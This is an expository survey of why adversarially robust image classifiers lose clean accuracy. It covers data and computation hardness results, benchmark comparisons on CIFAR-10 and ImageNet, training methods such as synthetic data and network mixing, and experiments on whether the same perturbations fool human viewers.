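Yang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of robust networks to how they are trained. They compared several methods by the generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on training images and on test images. They also tried adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Robust self-training here means minimising the sum of the ordinary loss and a weighted loss under attack. The two TRADES rows differ in the weight given to robustness.

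| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean gap | Robust gap | Clean accuracy with dropout | Robust accuracy with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 6.2 | 0.0 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 16.3 | 49.9 | 85.2% | 43.1% |
| Robust self-training | 83.9% | 41.8% | 15.9 | 43.5 | 85.5% | 40.2% |
| TRADES, lower weight | 85.6% | 46.6% | 14.2 | 47.7 | 86.4% | 49.0% |
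| TRADES, higher weight | 84.5% | 48.6% | 14.5 | 42.7 | 84.7% | 52.3% |

The robust scores come from a ten-step attack, and a stronger one lowered those of the robust networks by one to three points.

The more robust networks generally had smoother scores, as the theory predicts. Yang and colleagues estimated how fast each network's outputs could change around the test images. Their estimates were 426 for the standard network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 for TRADES with the higher weight. But smoothness was not sufficient. A method that penalises steep changes in the loss produced a network almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one, at 29, but it had only 21.3% robust accuracy and 80.7% clean accuracy.

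The generalisation gaps are large. The adversarially trained network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but 43.5% on the test images. Yang and colleagues take these gaps as a sign that the methods generalise badly and that the trade-off is not inherent. However, a network can memorise its training images even if the best robust classifier for new photographs is inaccurate, so such gaps are also compatible with the image claim.

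Dropout provides better evidence for their view. With TRADES, it raised both clean and robust accuracy, so the networks trained without it had not reached any unavoidable limit. With adversarial training and robust self-training, it raised clean accuracy by about 1.6 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. On SVHN, it improved both for every robust method, and robust self-training came within 1.5 points of the standard network's clean accuracy. On MNIST, the larger of two networks lost no clean accuracy, reaching 99.6% after TRADES and 99.5% after standard training. On CIFAR-10, though, the highest clean accuracy of any robust network with dropout was still 7.4 points below the standard network's.

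## Why a robust and accurate classifier can exist and still be hard to learn, 2018 to 2024

Even if Yang and colleagues are right that an accurate and robust classifier exists for benchmark images, training may fail to find it. Since 2018, researchers have constructed tasks where such a classifier exists but learning it takes too many examples, too much computation or too large a network. If photographs resemble these tasks, training could continue to produce a trade-off between robustness and accuracy for a long time, even if the images themselves do not require one.

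### When robustness needs more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared how many training examples a classifier needs to be accurate with how many it needs to be robust. In their main model of the data, each example is a list of d numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Examples labelled +1 scatter around an unknown list of averages, θ, and examples labelled −1 scatter around −θ.

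Suppose d = 10,000, the averages in θ come from a normal distribution with variance 1, and each number in an example has noise of standard deviation 5. A single labelled example is a noisy copy of θ or −θ. A classifier that uses this example to weight the numbers in new examples has over 99.9% clean accuracy, because the noise largely cancels across 10,000 numbers.

Even if an attacker can change every number by up to 0.9, someone who knows θ can classify almost every attacked example correctly, so a robust and accurate classifier exists. But a learner with only one training example averages at most about 52% robust accuracy, whatever method it uses.

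The attack cancels the learner's estimate of θ. After one example, the best estimate is that example divided by 26, with its sign flipped if the label is −1. Usually every number in this estimate is smaller than 0.9, so the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from each new +1 example and add it to each new −1 example. Given only that first example, both classes are then centred on zero, so the learner can only guess.

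More examples make the estimate of θ larger and more accurate, until the attacker can no longer cancel it. In this example, averaging about 60 examples gives 99% robust accuracy. More generally, Schmidt and colleagues prove that if the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one example is still enough for high clean accuracy, but robustness requires a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

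How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the distribution of the data. In a second model, every number in an input is either +1 or −1. A learner can round each number to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for both accuracy and robustness. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, and adding a similar thresholding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

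These results explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls, since the classifier learned from 60 examples is also highly accurate on unaltered examples.

### How correct examples can increase the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that humans are robust and accurate classifiers by definition, because researchers choose perturbations that people cannot notice. That choice could make people robust by definition, but not accurate. The paper's mathematical result doesn't depend on this argument, however. They show that training on perturbed examples can increase the error on clean inputs even in problems where the best rule is perfectly accurate and robust.

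In a version where each input is three numbers, the correct output is the first number plus the third. An attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to any input or subtract it, and neither changes the correct output.

The learner has one training example, the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1, and must choose a weight for each number. Many choices fit, and the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is (0, 0, 1). Robust training adds a perturbed copy, (1, 1, 0), also with output 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 1). The perturbation no longer changes the output, but the rule now uses the second number, which is irrelevant. If that number varies much more than the first, the rule's predictions on clean inputs get worse.

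The table gives the average squared error when the first two numbers are normally distributed with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 10. The last row is explained below.

| Training | Weights | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| With the perturbed copy | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | 10/11, 1/11, 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

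The perturbed copy constrained the first two weights to add up to 1 but did not determine either one. The learner's preference for small weights made them equal, which was a poor choice for these inputs. Enough varied examples would determine every weight and remove the error, so this trade-off comes from having too little data.

Unlabelled data can fix this problem. In robust self-training, the learner first trains in the standard way, uses the resulting classifier to label many unlabelled inputs, and then trains robustly on all the data. With the unlabelled inputs, the learner can detect that the second number varies more, so it gives that number little weight. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear problems without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never has a higher clean error than standard training, and its error under attack equals its clean error. *Adversarially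 Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general reason why unlabelled data helps. It splits the error under attack into an accuracy part and a stability part, and checking whether a classifier's answer is stable requires no labels.

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional unlabelled images, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

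| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, labelled images only | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial, labelled images only | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images improved both the clean and the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network. They also helped standard training, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows, where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points, down from 7.9. Lack of data therefore explains much of the original loss, but the experiment cannot show whether even more data would remove the rest.

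Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that more data might remove the trade-off, because the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. But such trends don't reliably predict the effect of adding still more data. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that in some simple models more data first widens the gap between robust and standard classifiers, and identifies when the gap starts to shrink. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a similar rise and fall when the attacker is weak, and the trade-off disappears in the limit of infinite data. When the attacker is strong enough to change the correct answer, the trade-off remains however much data there is.

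### When learning takes too much computation

A learner may have enough data and still be unable to find a robust classifier in a reasonable time. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) argues that this is a more likely problem than a shortage of data.

They first prove that robust learning often needs few examples. If the learner has a finite list of candidate classifiers and knows that one of them is robust, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A bad candidate soon fails on some example, so doubling the list raises the number of examples needed by only a fixed amount. But the learner may have to test every candidate, and the list may be too long for that to be practical.

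They then construct a task where no method of a very broad type can avoid this difficulty. Each input is a point in d-dimensional space. In most directions, both classes follow the same bell curve. In a few hidden directions, the points of one class cluster around certain positions and those of the other class in the gaps between them. The researchers chose the positions so that the mean, variance and many further statistics match the bell curve for both classes.

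Anyone who knows the hidden directions can tell the classes apart robustly, because the clusters are well separated. A learner who doesn't know them has to find them from the data, but the data's statistics contain almost no information about them. Bubeck and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to statistical queries (questions about averages over the data) needs exponentially many of them. Most known training methods are restricted in this way, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

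So far, even clean accuracy is hard to achieve. The last step makes it easy by adding a number to each input, which is 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. A classifier that uses only this number is perfectly accurate, but an attacker who can change inputs by more than ρ can erase the difference, which leaves the learner with the original hard problem.

The restriction to averages leaves open whether another kind of method would succeed. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced that restriction with a standard assumption from cryptography. One class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator based on a large number with two secret prime factors. Someone who knows the factors can tell the classes apart, but if the assumption holds, no fast algorithm can learn to do so from examples. Again,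 each input includes an extra number that reveals its label, which makes it easy to classify unperturbed inputs accurately.

In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) found that the classifier that uses the secret factors in this construction is fast only if the attacker changes a small, fixed number of bits, because it has to try every possible correction. They raised this limit by using error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that it can be recovered after some of its bits have changed. In their version, a fast classifier can withstand changes to an eighth of the bits, but learning any useful robust classifier is infeasible.

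Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse that bears more directly on photographs. If a task has a fast robust classifier but no fast algorithm can learn one, then the task provides a one-way function, a basic ingredient of cryptography that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. They would be very surprised if recognising objects in images provided one, so they suggest, optimistically, that a fast method of learning robust image classifiers exists and nobody has found it yet.

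The argument is suggestive, but it uses a demanding definition of "hard to learn", under which a single attack must defeat every fast learner. Learning to classify photographs robustly could be hard in a weaker sense that gives no way to build cryptography. "Fast" refers to how computation grows with the size of the problem, so a fast learner may still need too much computation for real images.

### Labels without a pattern

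Two other theorems use tasks that are easier to describe. Suppose each input is four numbers. The first three are each +1 or −1, which gives eight equally likely combinations. A secret table assigns a label of +1 or −1 to each combination, and the fourth number is 0.01 times that label.

Perfect clean accuracy requires no training, because the sign of the fourth number is always the correct label. But an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can set that number to zero. Someone with the secret table can ignore the fourth number, round the other three to +1 or −1 and look up the answer, which gives 100% robust accuracy at any budget below 1. A learner who has seen two of the eight combinations knows two entries in the table and must guess the other six. If all 256 possible tables are equally likely, this learner's average robust accuracy is 62.5%.

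Prach and Lampert enlarge the table until the training examples cover almost none of it. Their "No Free Robustness" theorem states that **for any number of training examples n, there is a family of two-class tasks with these properties:**

1. Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
2. A single learning method finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy on every task.
3. Every learning method has less than 51% robust accuracy on average over the tasks and training sets.

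For 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, 22 robust numbers and one fragile number are enough. The secret table then has about 4.2 million entries, and the examples reveal at most 1.2% of them. A learner who gets all of these right and guesses the rest averages about 50.6% accuracy. Each additional robust number doubles the table, so the data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

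Prach and Lampert also prove that an exponential amount of training data is always enough if a robust classifier exists and the inputs are bounded. A learner can give each input the label of its nearest training example. But for images the size of CIFAR-10's and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the number of examples their guarantee requires is about 3,700 digits long.

Their theorem is consistent with Bubeck and colleagues' earlier result that robust learning often needs few examples. In that result, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. A table with 4.2 million entries can be filled in 2 to the power of 4.2 million ways, and the logarithm of that number is still in the millions. Their theorem therefore describes a learner who does not know which tables are more plausible than others.

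Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, had already used a similar task to show that a network may be too small to represent the robust classifier, no matter how long it trains or how much data it has. They place inputs on a grid, give each grid point an arbitrary label, and attach a number to each input that is slightly above or below ½ depending on the label. A flat boundary at ½ separates the classes perfectly, and a fast algorithm can learn it. The grid points are also far apart, so the task meets Yang and colleagues' condition for a robust classifier to exist.

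An attacker can set the revealing number to ½, and the network must then encode the label of nearly every grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the number of possible labellings grows exponentially with the number of grid points. A network of moderate size can approximate only a tiny share of these labellings. For some labellings, robust error therefore stays above a fixed level unless the network is exponentially large. With 3,072 dimensions and classes as far apart as the CIFAR-10 training images, the lower bound on the number of parameters has about 345 digits, ignoring a constant factor.

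A far smaller network can fit a finite training set robustly. Li and colleagues prove that the number of parameters needed is roughly the number of images times the number of dimensions, which for CIFAR-10 is about 154 million before constants and logarithmic factors. They suggest this explains why adversarially trained networks do well on their training images and much worse on new ones.

Classifying photographs may require a much smaller network than the worst case because photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. If the data lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, the required network size is exponential in roughly k instead of the input dimension d. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about ten dimensions for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. But their result covers only perturbations that stay on the surface. An ordinary adversarial perturbation can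 change each pixel independently, which will usually move the image off the surface.

### Where the extra cost comes from

Two results from 2026 show more exactly when robustness needs additional data. Both measure the richness of a learner's class of candidate rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. In the worst case, ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that the same is true of robust learning if the class contains a perfectly robust rule. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) extends this to classes whose best rule makes some errors under attack.

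On this analysis, robust learning needs more examples in the No Free Robustness theorem because it needs a richer class of rules. A learner can be accurate with only the rule that reads the fragile number, but to be robust it needs a class that covers every possible secret table. That class has a VC dimension of 8 in the small example and about 4.2 million in the large one. Ordinary learning would need just as many examples if the fragile number were missing. The 2026 results also describe worst cases, so robustness can still require extra examples on a particular distribution, as it does in Schmidt and colleagues' model.

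They also suggest a change to adversarial training. Montasser explains that choosing the single rule that best fits the perturbed training examples can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. Both papers instead train many classifiers on random parts of the data and combine them by vote, a method called bagging. An attacker can defeat a single classifier with any perturbation that fools it, but defeating the vote requires one perturbation that fools at least half of the classifiers. For some classes, however, the number of training runs must grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave practical versions to future work.

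Prach and Lampert looked for signs that CIFAR-10 resembles their secret tables. They divided the images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. Without the first 512 components, only about 2% of the variation remained, but a standard network still reached about 85% clean accuracy. The first 16 components contained 72% of the variation, but a standard network trained on them alone reached only about 43%. So CIFAR-10 does have faint patterns that generalise much better than its strongest ones.

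The resemblance is only partial, because the components in between also matter. When the researchers removed components 17 to 512, a standard network still reached 86% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy was only 35%. On complete images, one of their networks reached 61.7% certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. With a secret table, no learner could do much better than chance on combinations it had not seen. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified robust accuracy.

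### What human vision adds

A person who is both accurate and robust would not contradict any of these theorems, since a suitable classifier exists in every case they cover. The No Free Robustness theorem applies to every learner, including people, so someone who studied 50,000 examples from one of its tasks would also average less than 51% accuracy under attack. But if people can recognise new photographs under attack, then photographs are not among the worst cases, and their labels must follow patterns that a learner can discover or already knows.

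People would show that present networks fall short of what is learnable if they were clearly more robust than those networks at a similar clean accuracy. They would not need to match the clean accuracy of the best standard network, as they would to refute the claim about images. This is also a better use of the human example than using it against the 2018 theorem, which no human result could refute.

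A person is also more than an existence proof. Unlike the classifier in the separation theorem, a brain is a physical object of limited size that developed in a limited time from limited experience. Degwekar and colleagues distinguish five possible situations in robust learning, and an accurate and robust person would bear on them differently:

| Possible situation | Would such a person count against it? |
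|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Yes |
| Robust classifiers exist, but all take too long to run | Yes |
| Learning one takes too many examples | Yes, for a learner that starts where people start |
| Learning one takes too much computation | Yes, for a learner that starts where people start |
| A practical training method exists, but nobody has found it | No |

The qualification in the third and fourth rows is important. All these theorems are about families of tasks, because no single task is hard for a learner that already has the answer built in. In the small example, a learner that starts with the correct secret table needs no training examples. Evolution may have given people part of the answer for natural images, so we cannot infer from human vision how much data or computation a network would need when it starts from random parameters. Someone who learns to recognise a new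 kind of animal from a few pictures also draws on years of visual experience, so the pictures are only a small part of the data behind that ability.

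## How much accuracy robust networks give up, 2018 to 2026

If training can miss the best robust classifier, the accuracy trained networks lose is only an upper limit on how much accuracy robustness requires giving up. On CIFAR-10, this limit has fallen. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the robust network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 was about 12 percentage points less accurate on clean images than today's best standard network. By 2025, a far more robust network was less than four points behind. The loss is larger on tasks with more classes.

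### What to compare a robust network with

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but rarely a standard network's accuracy on the same task. In July 2026 Bunzel supplied that comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. It covers four benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust networks lose on average, depending on which standard accuracy they are compared with.

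| Benchmark and budget | Robust networks | Best standard network | Median standard network | Same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The relevant gap for the image claim is the one between robust networks and the best standard network. But part of that gap may exist because the best standard network is larger or was trained on more photographs. On ImageNet, the best standard network is CoCa, with 91.0% accuracy, and its training included captioned pictures from outside ImageNet. Some of CoCa's lead may also come from reproducing ImageNet's wrong labels.

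Comparing networks of the same design is a better test of the training claim, because it removes most of these differences. Bunzel found published scores for the exact design in only 90 cases and used a similar design in another 94. On CIFAR-100, one of these substitutes looks like a mistake. The most robust network there has 75.1% clean accuracy, supposedly 20.2 points below its reference, which must therefore be 95.3%. That is the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A related standard network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0 points from exact matches are therefore a safer estimate than 17.5, although they rest on just ten networks. (Some figure captions in the paper also contradict its tables, which are the more consistent of the two.)

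Bunzel counts two robust networks that are more accurate than their standard counterparts, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget and one by 0.39 points on ImageNet. The paper's figures include a third, ahead by 0.17 points on CIFAR-10. Both CIFAR-10 cases are unconvincing because they use a substitute baseline that scores 95.34%, while WideResNet-28-10, a much smaller network than the robust ones, scores 96.0% after standard training. The ImageNet case uses an exact counterpart, but Bunzel deliberately chose the original training recipes even where improved ones exist, so the baseline may be out of date.

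Training the same network with and without adversarial training avoids these problems. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this on ImageNet with three transformers, which scored between 80.4% and 82.7% after standard training. Adversarial training lowered their accuracy by about ten points, slightly more than Bunzel's average.

### The best networks so far

Robust networks have become more accurate since 2018, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to how much accuracy they give up now. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison averaged 87.1% clean accuracy for 2018 and 91.4% for 2024, and the ten most robust average 93.65%. On ImageNet, the average rose from 62.6% for 2019 to 77.4% for 2024.

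The most robust CIFAR-10 network in that comparison has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists a stronger attack that lowers this to 73.10%, so a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was still first in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used it as a baseline.

The leaderboard does not include every network. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a transformer with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy, both higher than the leader's. Nothing from the second half of 2026 appears to have overtaken it. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026) trains networks on clean images mixed with perturbations of several sizes. Its WideResNet-28-10 has 94.2% clean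 accuracy but only 48.3% robust accuracy at 8/255. How much clean accuracy this network gives up depends on the standard network it is compared with. It is 1.8 points below Bunzel's figure for a standard network of the same design, but only 0.6 points below the one on RobustBench.

Progress at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has looked like this:

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
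| 2018 | WideResNet, original images only | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2023 | Larger WideResNet, 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Still larger WideResNet, 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MixedNUTS, a robust and a standard network combined | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| 2025 | Large transformer, synthetic images, longer training | 95.8% | 75.0% |

### More images without more photographs

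Most of the improvement came with synthetic images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image of a chosen class. Researchers generate millions of these labelled images and add them to the adversarial training data.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while training a smaller transformer. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy. With only synthetic images, it reached 94.4% and 73.6%. (The attack in this test was weaker than AutoAttack, so the robust figures are somewhat high.)

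The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the earlier networks had failed to learn information already in those images. For these networks, at least, most of the accuracy loss came from the training method. But the synthetic images might also help standard training, as extra photographs did for Raghunathan and colleagues. The comparison doesn't include the large transformer trained in the standard way on the same images.

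Wu and colleagues also found that clean and robust accuracy did not yet strictly trade off in their smaller transformer. Increasing the weight on robustness in TRADES from 2 to 6 should have raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, but both fell. Clean accuracy dropped from 95.2% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy dropped slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%.

Diffusion models can also help through their internal representations of images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) used these representations as well as generated images. During adversarial training, it trained the classifier to represent each perturbed image much as the diffusion model did. On CIFAR-10, with 50 million synthetic images, this raised a transformer's clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1% and its robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0%. Without synthetic images,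 it raised a WideResNet's clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and its robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%.

The gains extend to ImageNet, although the networks there start further behind. Adding four million synthetic images raised one of Huang and colleagues' networks from 71.9% clean and 49.4% robust accuracy to 74.4% and 54.3%, and adding the diffusion model's descriptions raised it to 76.3% and 56.4%.

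Large numbers of real photographs help too. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce the computation required, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a weak attack, then finished briefly on full-size images with a stronger one. The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, well above the 62.1% of the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison.

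### Combining a robust and a standard network

MixedNUTS averages the class probabilities of two networks, one robust and one standard, without training either further. It relies on the robust network being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack, and rescales that network's outputs to widen the difference.

Suppose the robust network gets 60% of the weight and the standard network gets 40%. Given an attacked picture of a cat, the robust network assigns 90% to "cat" and 5% to "dog". Even if the attack makes the standard network assign 100% to "dog", "cat" wins by 54% to 43%. But suppose the robust network narrowly misclassifies a clean picture of a dog, with 45% for "cat" and 40% for "dog". If the standard network assigns 100% to "dog", "dog" wins by 64% to 27%, which corrects the error.

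On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has about two points more clean accuracy than a similar robust network on its own, and about one point less robust accuracy. The gain in clean accuracy is much larger on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the best single network. Adaptive Smoothing, which also combines a standard network with a robust one, reaches 85.2% clean but only 38.7% robust accuracy.

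MixedNUTS loses little robustness because the standard network determines the label mostly when the robust network has low confidence, and an attacker could usually fool the robust network on those pictures anyway. It also adds little robustness on the pictures it newly labels correctly. MixedNUTS therefore shows that a classifier with 42% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 can be much more accurate on clean images than adversarial training alone suggests. It does not show whether any classifier could label those extra pictures correctly under attack.

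### Sparing the pixels that matter

If adversarial training loses accuracy by destroying useful but fragile features, a trainer could try to protect some of them. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) mark the salient pixels of each training image, those that matter most for recognising the object. The attacker may not change these pixels during training but may change any pixel in testing.

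Either a person or a network can mark the pixels. For CIFAR-10, Redgrave and Czajka used an adversarially trained network and took the smallest set of pixels that accounted for half of its total sensitivity to the image. The results at 8/255 differed between two network designs:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary adversarial training | 74.4% | 28.4% |
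| ResNet-18 | Salient pixels spared | 82.3% | 35.1% |
| WideResNet-34 | Ordinary adversarial training | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| WideResNet-34 | Salient pixels spared | 86.1% | 36.5% |

The smaller network improved in both clean and robust accuracy. The larger one gained about two points of clean accuracy but lost nine of robust accuracy, which is the usual trade-off. At a budget of 1/255, sparing the salient pixels improved both measures for both networks.

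The same experiments included photographs of 200 bird species, where adversarial training reduced clean accuracy far more. A standard ResNet-50 identified 73.7% of the birds, and an adversarially trained one only 34.6%. Sparing the pixels inside human-drawn outlines of the birds raised clean accuracy to 52.3%, and sparing pixels chosen by a network raised it to 57.2%. None of these networks had more than about 5% robust accuracy at 8/255, which is too low to be useful.

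### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

Adversarial training need not lower clean accuracy if robustness is not the main aim. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes AdvProp, which trains a network on both clean and perturbed images. Many networks rescale their internal signals using the average and spread of the current batch of images. These statistics differ between clean and perturbed images, so AdvProp keeps separate scaling values for each and uses only the clean set in testing. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, one of the best networks of the time, by 0.7 points.

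*RobustART* (2021) found a similar benefit without separate scaling. Adversarial training at a budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual one for ImageNet, raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks. The perturbations in such cases act as data augmentation. Both results count against the idea that a network must lose fragile features whenever it trains on perturbed images, though neither shows that networks can become robust at the usual budgets without losing accuracy.

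### How much of the loss could be inherent

A trained network puts an upper limit on how much clean accuracy must be given up for robustness, but only for levels of robustness up to its own. The large transformer of Wu and colleagues has about 75% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, assuming that AutoAttack found nearly all the errors. Its clean accuracy is 4.2 points below 100%, the most any classifier can reach, so that level of robustness cannot require giving up more than 4.2 points. The 2018 network in the table put the limit at about 13 points, for only 44% robust accuracy. The early networks therefore lost much more accuracy than their robustness required.

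Higher levels of robustness could still require giving up more accuracy. No network has 95% robust accuracy at this perturbation budget, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect scaling to level off near 90%. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attribute this expected plateau partly to perturbed images that also fool people.

The remaining 3.7-point gap between the transformer and the best standard network may exist because some CIFAR-10 pictures are impossible to classify without fragile features, or because training is still too weak for networks to learn the robust ones. Recent results suggest that weak training causes at least part of the gap. Wu and colleagues raised both accuracies by training longer, and again by using a larger network. But these gains could still stop before robust networks match standard ones.

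The larger losses on harder tasks are just as ambiguous. Bird species differ in fine details that a small perturbation might erase, which would make the loss inherent. But the bird dataset has only about 30 training images per species, compared with 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10 and 500 in CIFAR-100. Robust training may need more. Training on thousands of photographs of each species would help separate the two explanations.

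On CIFAR-10, robust networks now match individual people in clean accuracy. The transformer's 95.8% equals the average of the best students in Ho-Phuoc's experiment. One of those students would be a better example of an accurate and robust classifier than this network only if they kept more than 75% accuracy under attack at the same budget.

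## How robust humans are to the same perturbations, 2018 to 2026

The argument from human vision now depends on whether small perturbations change people's answers. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues noted that nobody had tested this thoroughly. Researchers have since run several experiments, all with perturbations computed on networks, because nobody can compute them on a person's brain. Perturbations from standard networks rarely change what people see when they have time to look, but those from robust networks often do, sometimes within the benchmark budget.

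### Perturbations computed on standard networks

A perturbation that fools one network often fools others, even networks with a different design. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether such perturbations also fool people. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, some of which first blurred the picture towards its edges, as the human eye does. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, eight times the ImageNet benchmark budget, and people could see the changes on the screen. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further visual processing. They then chose between two names, such as "cat" and "dog".

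Any visible pattern can make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested each perturbation upside down. A flipped perturbation is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks less than 2% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), lists how many people did worse on the perturbed pictures:

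| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with flipped perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The effect was fairly consistent but small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to report the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They estimate that the perturbations raised people's error rate by four to nine percentage points compared with the flipped versions.

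Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations pushed people towards a particular wrong answer. For example, they perturbed a picture of an airplane so that networks would call it a dog, then asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted class more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to recognize.

With more time, people's accuracy mostly recovered. According to the earlier version of the paper, the true class was still obvious in most pictures on longer viewing. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs at the same budget. The participants misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of those with flipped perturbations. This difference may exist only because the perturbations hid useful parts of the animals.

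These experiments avoid the problem of using people as their own reference classifier, because unhurried people set the true labels and hurried people take the test. Elsayed and colleagues could therefore conclude that they had fooled the hurried viewers without changing what the pictures showed. They added that fooling unhurried people would require a better source of true labels than human judgment.

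Veerabadran and colleagues found a way to detect much weaker effects without imposing a time limit. They showed about 390 people two copies of the same picture, say an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. They had perturbed one copy to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make networks classify it as a truck. Since neither copy looked like a cat, even a faint influence could affect the choice. The perturbations had ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255.

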